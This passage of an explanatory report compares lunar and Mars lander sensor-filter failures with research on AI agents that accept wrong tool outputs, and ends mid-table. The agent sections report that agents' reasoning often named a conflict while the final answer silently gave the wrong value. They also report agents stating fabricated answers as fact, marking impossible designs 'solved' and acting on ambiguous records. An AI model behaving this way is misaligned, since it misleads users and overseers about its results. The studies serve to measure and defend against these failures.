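| Japan time | True altitude | What the lander did |
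|---|---|---|
| 00:40 | about 100 km | Began its descent |
| Some time later | rose by about 3 km at the rim | Rejected the rangefinder's readings from then on |
| About 01:43, the scheduled landing time | about 5 km | Slowed to under 1 m/s, with an estimated altitude of zero |
| After 01:43 | under 5 km | Kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell |

The rim explains only 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace does not account for the rest. The IMU-based estimate may have drifted once the rangefinder could no longer correct it, or the ground may have continued to drop beyond the rim.

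Descending slowly until something touches the ground sounds like a safe thing to do, but it only works close to the surface. At 1 metre per second, 5 kilometres takes 83 minutes, and the engines have to hold the lander up against lunar gravity (1.62 metres per second squared) the whole time. That takes as much thrust as changing the lander's speed by 8,100 metres per second, about five times the speed of a low lunar orbit. A fall from the full 5 kilometres would have ended at

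√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 metres per second

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was a deliberate choice to protect the lander against a failed sensor. According to Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, it was meant to stop abrupt altitude values from upsetting the lander's motion. Both aims were sensible, but nobody had properly tested the filter against the ground on the lander's route, which was certain to cross the rim of a well-known crater. ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the new terrain.

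### How one rejection became permanent

A filter of this kind can keep rejecting correct readings. When the software rejects a reading, it doesn't correct its estimate, so the next reading is just as far from the estimate and the software rejects that one too. HAKUTO-R's rangefinder could have gone on measuring perfectly without its readings ever coming back within the limit.

Mars Polar Lander's radar check had the same weakness. On HAKUTO-R it probably cost the mission.

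Schiaparelli's override would have helped ispace's lander, because forcing the altimeter back into the navigation loop would have restored a correct altitude. The lander's attitude was also good, since it finished its planned braking upright. Both teams had decided in advance that a disagreement with the altimeter would mean the altimeter was wrong, but ispace's software rejected its readings while Schiaparelli's used them anyway.

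### When a sudden change is real

ESA's inquiry proposed that later landers check for sudden changes in altitude, which is similar to the rule that caused HAKUTO-R to reject a true altitude. Both treat a large jump as an error, and on Schiaparelli that would have been correct.

The difference lies in how the landers were moving. An altimeter measures height above whatever ground is below, so its reading changes for two reasons:

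change in altitude per second = climb rate − (horizontal speed × slope of the ground)

Suppose the ground falls away at 30 degrees, a slope of about −0.58 in the formula. A lander crossing it at, say, 300 metres per second gains about 170 metres of altitude every second from the terrain alone, and 3 kilometres in under 20 seconds. At 10 metres per second sideways, it gains only about 6 metres per second. A limit on sudden altitude changes is therefore fairly safe for a lander hanging from a parachute, which moves mostly downwards, but dangerous for a Moon lander that is still shedding its orbital speed.

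Phoenix, NASA's 2008 Mars lander, would also have rejected HAKUTO-R's true altitude reading, because its software treated any increase in radar altitude as an echo from the discarded heat shield. That assumption was reasonable for a lander under a parachute above the northern plains, which Grover and colleagues describe as fairly uniform and benign.

A sign check needs no such assumption, because a flying lander can't be below the ground, whatever the terrain. On HAKUTO-R it would probably have fired soon after 01:43, because the estimated altitude had reached zero and the lander was still descending. By then the software should also have expected a touchdown within seconds. The inquiry also suggested comparing the altitude with the pre-flight timeline, but on HAKUTO-R that would have supported the wrong value, because the estimate reached zero at about the scheduled landing time.

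An alarm at 01:43 might still have come in time. If the lander had then gone back to its rangefinder, fallen freely for 2.5 kilometres and braked with a thrust of twice its lunar weight, it would have used as much fuel as 111 seconds of hovering, according to a calculation that ispace did not publish. The report does not state how long the fuel lasted.

### Where to set the limit

A filter can accept a bad reading, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a good one, which is a *false rejection*. Raising the limit causes more false acceptances and fewer false rejections.

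The next table shows this with invented numbers. Over flat ground, a good reading differs from the estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 200 metres. A faulty sensor's error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 kilometres. The third column adds a 3-kilometre drop that the estimate does not include.

| Limit | Good reading rejected, flat ground | Good reading rejected, after the drop | Bad reading accepted |
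|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 1.2% | almost always | 5% |
| 1,000 m | about 1 in 1.7 million | almost always | 10% |
| 3,500 m | practically never | 0.6% | 35% |

The best limit depends on how often the sensor fails. If p is the chance of a faulty sensor, and either kind of mistake destroys the lander, then

chance of loss = p × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − p) × (false rejection rate)

With p at 1 per cent and flat ground, a limit of 1,000 metres gives a loss rate of 0.1 per cent, and a limit of 3,500 metres gives 0.35 per cent. An engineer who had simulated only flat ground would pick 1,000 metres, with good figures to support the choice. But with the drop on the route, the lander is lost about 99 times in 100 under the 1,000-metre limit and about once in 100 under the 3,500-metre limit. More simulations over flat ground would not have revealed this, just as more runs with Schiaparelli's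 parachute model would not have revealed the missing force.

The formula assumes that one reading decides the outcome. A design can avoid much of the trade-off by having the software take another reading a moment later, because rejecting a good reading then does very little harm. The rejection becomes fatal when it lasts for the rest of the descent.

The software also needs a way to decide when to resume using a sensor it has rejected. After the lander passes over a cliff, the altitudes from a working rangefinder and a working IMU differ, but their rates of change match again. With a frozen or erratic sensor, both would usually differ. A filter could therefore accept the rangefinder's readings again once they have matched the IMU's descent rate for several seconds, then correct the altitude. This is this report's suggestion, not ispace's. It would miss some false readings, since the false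 altitude from Phoenix's radar in simulation decreased much as a real one would.

Including a terrain map in the estimate would address the problem more directly, because the software would then predict the drop. It would still need some tolerance near a cliff, where a small error in horizontal position can change the predicted altitude by kilometres.

### Two Moon landings with poor altitude data

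ispace's next lander, RESILIENCE, had a rangefinder that really did let it down. It came down on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced the crash to the rangefinder's hardware, which delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The company found no fault in the guidance software or the propulsion system. It ruled out an installation error and thought it likely that the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

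Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, puts the first altitude reading at less than half a mile up, or about 800 metres. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, contact ended at 193 metres with the lander moving at 42 metres per second. If all of that speed was downward, stopping in the remaining distance would have taken

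42² / (2 × 193) + 1.62 ≈ 6.2 metres per second squared

of thrust, nearly four times the lander's weight on the Moon. Without braking, it had about four seconds left.

This crash weakens the case for the filter on Mission 1. RESILIENCE could not land when its altitude readings came late, and ispace had planned to fly the same basic model again after Mission 1 without major modifications. Permanently rejecting a faulty rangefinder's readings would therefore have done little for Mission 1 either, unless the lander was already near the ground. The filter could protect the lander from brief glitches, but rejecting readings temporarily is enough for those.

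*Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials said the software fixes made after Mission 1 had worked. The flight can't have been a hard test of them, though, because the sensor returned no valid readings until the last kilometre, so the filter had little data to check.

Moon Monday reports that RESILIENCE carried a different rangefinder from the one on Mission 1 because the supplier had discontinued that model. A replacement part needs its own tests at the edge of its range, much as Schiaparelli's IMU needed a test above its limit. ispace plans to reselect its landing sensors and expand its testing, at an extra cost of up to 1.5 billion yen across its next two missions.

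Athena, the lander on Intuitive Machines' IM-2 mission, reached the surface near the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025 but did not land upright. In Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown*, chief executive Steve Altemus says noise and distortion in the laser altimeter's signal prevented accurate readings. He also blames the terrain, the lighting and the tuning of the software that recognised craters.

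This combination shows that a second source may not be a reliable fallback. Crater recognition needs clear images, but the low polar sun gave long shadows and dim light, so the lander's camera navigation and altimeter both had problems on the same descent. A consistency check could have shown that the two disagreed, but it could not have produced a good altitude from two poor sources. Altemus's list does not show how much each problem contributed, so IM-2 is weaker evidence than either ispace mission.

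### How Phoenix handled the touchdown signal

Phoenix faced Mars Polar Lander's original problem because it used the lander NASA had built for a cancelled 2001 mission. It also kept the rule that contact by any one of its three legs would stop the engines.

Phoenix's legs were due to unfold much higher than Mars Polar Lander's, at about 10.1 kilometres, according to *Mars Phoenix Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation Design and Modelling Analysis* by Prince, Desai and colleagues. That left almost three minutes before touchdown, compared with about one for the earlier lander. The extra time gave no protection by itself, because a stored TRUE would still be there three minutes later.

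Phoenix was also due to descend its last 52 metres at little more than 2 metres per second. A false engine cutoff at 40 metres would still have destroyed it, because it would have hit the ground at about 17 metres per second. It therefore needed the software repair as much as its predecessor had.

Grover and colleagues list the touchdown bug among the faults that shaped the Phoenix design from the start, and Hsu (2008), in *How NASA's Phoenix Will Land on Mars*, reports that engineers corrected it. Neither describes the new code, but the 2001 team had already written a one-line fix, so Phoenix probably flew with that line or something close to it. David Spencer, the deputy project manager, told Computerworld's *Back to Mars* that the team had also redone the testing that had missed the fault.

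The team also looked for new faults. Project manager Barry Goldstein writes in *Working with a Team of Zealots & Skeptics* (2013) that the earlier review boards had left 42 actions to complete. He told his engineers that if they did only those, he would recommend against launching. He had deliberately mixed people who believed in the old design with people who doubted it. Among other problems, they found connectors that might stick in the cold and debris from the discarded cruise stage that could catch up with the lander, neither of which a check on altitude or touchdown would have caught.

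For the radar, Phoenix relied heavily on testing the sensor itself. NASA's *Intense Testing Paved Phoenix Road to Mars* (2008) reports more than 60 hours of flight tests, with 72 drops at three sites, more than for all the agency's earlier Mars missions combined. Moving a filter's limit only trades one kind of error for the other. Such testing is expensive, but it can reduce both at once, because engineers who know a radar's faults can fix some of them and write narrower rules for the rest.

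Phoenix also had a fallback for opening its parachute. Either a measured deceleration or an estimated speed could trigger the opening. Grover and colleagues explain that engineers tuned the two triggers so that deceleration would very probably come first, with speed as a backup if the deceleration signal failed to arrive. Setting the speed trigger to come later reduced the danger that it would open the parachute too soon.

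### The next European lander

ESA's next attempt to land on Mars is the larger mission that Schiaparelli was meant to prepare for, and it will carry the Rosalind Franklin rover. ESA originally planned to use a Russian-built lander in 2020, and Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reported that it would have a European IMU of a different design from Schiaparelli's. ESA has since switched to a European landing platform. *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin rover will have a European landing platform* (2025) reports that Airbus will build it, with launch in 2028 and landing in 2030. The new platform may not use the IMU planned for the Russian-built lander.

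The inquiry advised that navigation should keep working through whatever motion the parachute causes, and a new IMU alone would not achieve that. Engineers would still have to measure the unit's limit and its persistence time, and decide what the software does while the saturation flag is set. A second IMU would help only if it could measure faster rotation than the first.

ESA's *Landing sideways* (2026) describes drop tests of the platform in which engineers released a full-scale model at up to 4 metres per second onto a surface tilted by 20 degrees. Its four legs absorbed the impact every time. These tests show a good deal about the legs but nothing about how a gyroscope would behave under a supersonic parachute. Unlike Schiaparelli, the platform has legs, which can produce false signals when they unfold. If it stops its engines on contact, its software will need protection from those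 signals.

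## Do AI agents notice wrong or impossible tool outputs?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or another language model, and acting on what they return. The tool's output, called the tool return, reaches the agent as text. The agent therefore acts on information it did not observe itself. When it searches for the name of the German chancellor, it has only the text of the results, just as Schiaparelli's software had only a number for its altitude.

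An agent also has an advantage over a lander because it can often answer from what it learned in training, without the tool. It can then check the tool's output against that answer. Researchers can test whether agents do this by deliberately giving them wrong tool outputs.

### Fourteen models and three corrupted tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools. They changed only the part of each tool output that mattered for the answer.

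The web search test used 418 factual questions, and another model worked a wrong answer into the search results. Some wrong answers were plausible, such as naming the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one. Others were correct answers to unrelated questions, so the results gave "11" as the chancellor. The rest were invented names, such as Teslan Fengrave, or extreme numbers, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971.

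The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that summarises a document for the agent. The researchers either replaced a main claim in its summary with a false one or added a false claim. The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

They measured two rates:

adoption rate = runs with the corrupted content in the final answer / runs in which the agent received it

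override rate = the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool

A question counts towards the override rate if the model got it right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives the averages over all 14 models.

| Tool | What was wrong | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
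| Search | Invented name or extreme number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

A simple plausibility check rules out "11" as a chancellor, because a chancellor is a person. Agents rejected most unrelated answers but still adopted about one in eight. Some of those may have fitted the question better than "11" did, since one name can replace another. The 36.9 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it mixes absurd numbers with invented names, and an invented name looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

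### When trusting the tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault. Without search, the models answered 54.7 per cent of the factual questions correctly. Suppose that a search tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and that its errors are independent of the model's. The cases in which exactly one of them is right divide as follows:

tool right, model wrong: 0.95 × 0.453 ≈ 0.430

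model right, tool wrong: 0.05 × 0.547 ≈ 0.027

An agent that always trusted the tool would be right about 16 times as often as one that always trusted its memory. The override rate is only a partial answer to this objection, because an agent doesn't know in advance which of its answers are correct.

The evidence that models rely too much on tools is stronger where they had good reason to be confident in their own answers. Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results. In arithmetic, the four GPT models solved 85 to 94 per cent of the problems unaided, but adopted the tool's wrong number on 49 to 60 per cent of the problems they could solve.

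The source of a number also mattered. Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of the wrong numbers from the code executor but only 1.8 per cent of the same numbers from the user, so they were evidently able to reject them. Some of the difference may come from following instructions, because the prompt for the code executor told the agent to use the tool. There was no such gap for search.

Yang and colleagues also tried longer tasks. In one set, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got over 98 per cent right with working tools, but only 20 to 26 per cent when both tool outputs were wrong. On multiple-choice questions about long documents, the override rate reached 91.9 per cent, but some of the answers that the models supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses. The models got only 40 per cent right without the tool, and someone guessing among four options has a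 16 per cent chance of getting at least two out of three attempts right.

### Numbers with the wrong sign

A reversed sign is the closest parallel to Schiaparelli's negative altitude. It is often easy to spot, because a positive number raised to any power stays positive, and the sign of a product follows from the signs of its factors.

For errors of up to a factor of 2, the models adopted 56.3 per cent of the wrong results with the correct sign and 14.7 per cent of those with a reversed sign. Gemini-3.7-flash and Gemma-4-31B never adopted a result with a reversed sign, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 43.8 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every corrupted logarithm, about half of which had the wrong sign.

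Rejecting results with impossible signs did little to stop other errors. Gemma-4-31B adopted 48 per cent of the corrupted results for powers. Only about half of the corrupted results had kept their sign, so it must have accepted at least 92 per cent of those, a figure calculated here and not in the study. This may be because powers are hard to work out without a tool. The model adopted no corrupted results for addition, which is easy to check.

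### A conflict in the reasoning, the wrong value in the answer

Schiaparelli's software detected that its radar and IMU disagreed, but still used both. Some agents did something similar. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that models produced just before a wrong final answer. Full reasoning was available for two Qwen models.

| Code executor runs that adopted the wrong number | Qwen3-30B-Think | Qwen3-235B-Think |
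|---|---|---|
| Runs | 355 | 173 |
| Reasoning mentioned a conflict | 312 (88%) | 166 (96%) |
| Reasoning contained the correct value | 259 (73%) | 111 (64%) |
| Answer warned the user | 0 | 12 (7%) |

In most of these runs, then, the agent had already written the right answer when it gave the wrong one. The conflict figures are probably a little too high because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. The figures for two GPT models were only 4 and 14 per cent, but their developer releases summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out mentions of a conflict.

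Agents warned the user in 4.2 per cent of all adopting runs with search or code, including runs where their reasoning had not mentioned a conflict. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, produced two-thirds of the warnings, and without it the figure falls to 1.5 per cent. The prompts required a final line with the answer, but agents could still have written a warning above it.

Most models called the code executor more often when its output was wrong. This helped less than it might have because the tool applied the same factor every time, so rerunning the same code gave the same wrong number. A program that printed the number 1 would have exposed the fault immediately.

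A tool fault that lasts for only one call can still lead an agent to a wrong answer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, corrupted at most one tool call per maths problem. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100 to 72.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100 to 81.5 per cent. The sample was small, with 31 problems.

### Errors that announce themselves

Agents notice a failure much more often when the tool reports it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on multi-step tasks and introduced one fault per run. Agents treated an explicit error message, such as a timeout, as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs. They treated a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent, as a problem in 58.8 per cent.

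Even that overstates how often agents detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs where nothing was wrong. But the test counted only what agents wrote, so it would have missed an agent that corrected the error without saying so.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, traced such errors through to the final answer. They tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools, using real files and databases in an isolated environment. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 per cent of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Typically the agent had accepted the faulty data when it first received them and based the rest of its answer on them, much as Schiaparelli's software kept adding correct rotations to a wrong attitude estimate.

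### Larger and newer models

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive. Yang and colleagues also gave four larger models 90 of the search questions, with plausible wrong answers in the search results.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models but still high. They are also imprecise. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14 to 55 per cent.

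Newer models do very well on a related test. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a steel beam loaded beyond the point of collapse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, including designs only 0.01 per cent beyond the limit. None of the three rejected a possible design.

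Older models did far worse. Of 20 impossible beams in the main test, Opus 5 rejected one and Opus 4.8 none, although both could calculate the collapse load accurately when asked for it separately. In 27 replies, these two models stated or printed the violation and still marked the problem "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether a new set of designs was feasible, Opus 5 got every one right, but in full answers the result of this check often didn't change the status it gave. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, rejected only three of the 20 beams and gave no answer for 15.

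The impossible values in this test came from the task, not from a tool. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested tool faults on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. In one set of experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case from which recovery was possible, but most of those faults came with an error message. Neither test covers plausible but wrong values from a tool, the kind of error that agents adopted most often, so the progress on impossible values may not carry over to them.

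### What reduced adoption, and what it cost

Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt on six models: compare the tool's return with what the agent already knew (*compare*), make a different kind of check if the two conflicted (*verify*), and report conflicts to the user (*disclose*). The table shows how often agents adopted plausible errors, with accuracy under correct returns in brackets.

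| Prompt | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The verify prompt gave the best balance, since it reduced adoption with all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. The compare prompt lowered search accuracy by 3.3 points, nearly all of it from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. That model also received a corrupted result in far fewer runs under this prompt than under the others, so it was probably searching less and relying on its memory.

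A vaguer instruction may not help. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each tool call had returned what they expected. They detected 59.6 per cent of silent errors with the instruction and 60.6 per cent without it.

Labels on the search results had a small effect. When Yang and colleagues marked corrupted results as having low reliability and told the agents to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent. They tested the labels only on corrupted results, so the harm from wrongly labelling a good result is unknown.

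Further training did little good. The best result came from training Qwen3-30B on pairs of responses and rewarding the one that resisted the wrong return. This lowered adoption of wrong returns by 4.7 points, but also lowered accuracy with correct returns by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful runs lowered its accuracy by 11 points and raised its adoption rate by 12. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers changed accuracy by no more than a point but increased adoption in two of three models.

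The last method, activation steering, changes a model's internal values while it generates text. In three models, a simple classifier could use these values to separate correct returns from corrupted ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the model had accepted the return. The steering therefore pushed the values in the direction associated with corrupted returns. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-30B over 100 arithmetic problems.

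| Steering strength | Wrong numbers adopted | Accuracy with wrong returns | Accuracy with correct returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

At full strength the model adopted hardly any wrong numbers, but it also failed on 90 per cent of the problems with a working tool. This resembles the trade-off in setting the limit on HAKUTO-R's altitude filter. The model also needs a fallback when it rejects a number. The second column of figures shows that it adopted fewer wrong numbers at a strength of 0.5 than at 0.25 but gave fewer correct answers.

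### Questions, actions and real incidents

These experiments deliberately put errors into tool outputs, so their rates do not show how often agents mislead people in ordinary use, which also depends on how often real tools are wrong. If 1 per cent of search results contained a plausible error and agents adopted 68 per cent of those errors, about 0.7 per cent of searches would lead to a wrong answer.

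Most of the tasks were also questions, and a user can still check a wrong answer, whereas nobody could restart Mars Polar Lander's engines. Kraishan's agents could change files and make bookings in simulated environments, where a silent error made little difference to the outcome. About 60 per cent of the runs with a silent error ended in the same state as a run without faults, compared with a 63 per cent match between two runs without faults. A wrong value often affected what the agent reported but not what it did.

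*From Evidence to Action* (2026) used simulated tasks to test consequential actions more directly. Some agents acted even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence. They reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) also documents 22 silent failures outside the laboratory, in a personal assistant system that Wu runs. In one, a malformed character made a request fail during a nightly job that looked for themes in about 290 notes. The program saved the error messages where it should have saved the findings. A language model then received these messages as data and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The notes contained nothing about such a crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

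In another incident, a stored alert caused an error later, as Mars Polar Lander's stored touchdown signal did. The system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message and never removed it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a current task and told the user to give a background program full disk access. Wu's account covers a single system and has not been independently checked, but he published the full incident reports.

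Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, reports a case closer to Schiaparelli's saturated gyroscope. In a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York, the search tools worked correctly, but their output omitted limits such as the maximum number of results. If a search were capped at 50 results, for example, getting 50 would show only that there are at least 50. The agent could not see these limits and gave users wrong or incomplete information. When Jeffries added the missing details to the output, unsupported claims fell substantially for three of the four types of failure he tested.

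## Checks and fallbacks for AI agents

Telling agents to check their tools only slightly changed how often they accepted wrong outputs, so much of the protection has to come from the *harness*, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results to it. A harness is ordinary software, much like a lander's flight code, and the two accidents suggest six rules for designing one. Experiments on agents are relevant to all six rules, but few experiments tested a rule directly.

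### Check combinations of values, not only ranges

Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal had a normal value, but the lander was still too high to have touched down. Many harnesses run a schema check, which tests whether a tool's output has the right fields and data types. It can miss the same kind of error, such as a return flight dated before the outbound flight, because each date is valid by itself.

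*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with this fault in a simulated airline's customer service. The same tool return included the outbound date, so the agents had enough information to spot the contradiction, but they used the impossible date in all 149 runs. A schema check flagged none of 120 runs containing this fault or one of three others. A program that used rules mined from correct database records flagged 103 of the 120 (calculated from the published rates) and none of 40 fault-free runs. The rules came from the same simulated databases, so messier data would probably cause some false alarms.

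The rule also applies to what an agent sends to a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a test that replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. Comparing each call with the user's request should catch such errors. Gurram reports that such a check separated faulty runs from clean ones, but this was partly because of how the faults were constructed. Its value in real use is therefore unknown.

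The main limit is that many tool returns have no equivalent of the physical equations that link a lander's altitude, speed and attitude. No equation links a country to the name of its chancellor, for example. He and colleagues also changed the recorded option of an item in a customer's order, as if a shop had noted the wrong size. The new value was plausible, so only the product record could expose the error. Agents adopted the value in 47 of 58 runs. Checking values like this requires a second source. Without one, the agent can only state where the value came from.

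### Read again before an irreversible step

Mars Polar Lander's software could act on a touchdown reading that was about a minute old. An agent does something similar when it sees that a folder is empty, works on something else and then deletes the folder without checking again. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that nothing changes between two of an agent's actions.

One defence is to give each stored value an expiry time. If a value changes at random moments, on average once every T minutes, then after t minutes

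chance that it has changed = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If a stock count changes every 20 minutes on average, a five-minute-old reading has a 22 per cent chance of being out of date. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent means discarding the reading after about a minute. These figures come only from a calculation, as the experiments on agents tested fresh checks, not expiry times.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They tested a worst case on a real database by deliberately changing the data just before the operation, after any second reading. Unsafe changes occurred in 45.5 per cent of trials, whether or not the data had been read a second time. The remedy is to make the check part of the action, so that the database checks the data at the moment it makes the change. The table compares three conditions.

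| Condition tested during the action | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | none |
| This record has not changed | 80% | none |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | none |

The last condition is clearly the best of the three, but it protects only against dangers its designers listed. It missed all five hazards that the researchers had left off the list. The harness itself should also record the data version, because when the language models supplied it, some gave the wrong number, and 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe changes.

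An agent should also read the result after acting. In another test by He and colleagues, the airline's tool reported success without changing the booking. GPT-5.6-luna read the booking back before relying on the message in all 29 runs and accepted the false report in one. DeepSeek-V4-pro never read the booking back and accepted the false report in all 30 runs. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to read the booking again raised acceptance of the false report from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A harness could read the result back automatically.

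### Pass on flags such as "truncated"

Schiaparelli's IMU raised a flag when it saturated, but ESA's inquiry found that the navigation software kept treating the sensor's maximum reading as a true measurement. In AI agents, warnings like this often don't reach the model.

For *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had a language model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that did not come from benchmarks, about two in five of those that limited their results gave no sign that more existed. One tool for the payment company Stripe drops the "has_more" flag that Stripe's own interface provides. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no field for marking a tool result as partial.

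The harness can also truncate a complete result before passing it to the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports that one harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, and broke the data's format every time. It kept only the first 6,000 characters. Among the truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3 per cent of calls and another in only 4.7 per cent.

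Zhao and colleagues also measured how agents respond to signs of missing data. In one of 16 tasks, a user asked the agent to cancel "the" flight reservation under a name that matched two reservations. The agent should have asked which one before cancelling either. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Older models | Three newest models |
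|---|---|---|
| One reservation | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were cautious only when something indicated a second reservation. The note also stopped them from acting when there was just one reservation, because "may match" could apply to either case. A count distinguishes the two, so a flag should include how much is missing where possible.

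The newest models also fetched the second reservation whenever they saw the count. This may be a recent improvement. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that shortens tool results for several coding agents and found no case in which an agent asked for the next part.

If the harness cannot supply the missing data, it may be safer to withhold the partial data too. Kaynar and colleagues kept a fault in the same place and varied only what the tool returned. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 per cent when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. With the message, correct answers rose from 42.0 to 60.5 per cent, because more agents looked for the answer elsewhere.

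### When two sources disagree, suspect both

Schiaparelli's designers had decided in advance that if the radar and IMU disagreed, the radar was wrong. Agents also seem to favour one source, but which one depends on the question. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a user asked for an action such as deleting a folder and said the folder was empty, while the record showed one item in it. This conflict made older models more careful. They went ahead in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent when the user made no such claim. But when the user wrongly said that only one reservation matched, they acted in 78 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent without the claim.

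Stopping is a good first response, but the agent then needs a third piece of information to find the error. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match, and when that was the wrong customer, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In another version, the tool also asked for a street address and returned an account only if it matched. This prevented changes to the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, about the same as when no other customer shared the name and zip code. The fix works only if the user knows the address and gives it truthfully.

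Agreement between two sources is also weak evidence if they can share an error. Schiaparelli's two altitude estimates, for example, shared an attitude error. In 81 runs, He and colleagues altered the authoritative record to match the false value. Agents adopted the false value in all 81, compared with 69 of 81 when the record was correct. Neither study measured whether agents that notice a conflict then question both sources, so that part of the rule remains untested.

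### Define the fallback before the fault

Schiaparelli's software detected a conflict but had no way to calculate a new attitude. As a fallback, an agent could try another tool, ask the user, report the failure, or answer from what the model learned in training.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured how good the last of these is. They ran the same agent with correct tool returns (*clean*), wrong ones (*corrupted*), and returns that contained no evidence (*no feedback*). The tests were HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia pages; FEVER, which asks agents to check claims against evidence; and school maths problems with a calculator. The corrupted search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages, and the corrupted calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10 per cent. HotpotQA is scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct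 answer, and the other two tests by percentage correct.

| Test | Model | Clean | No feedback | Corrupted |
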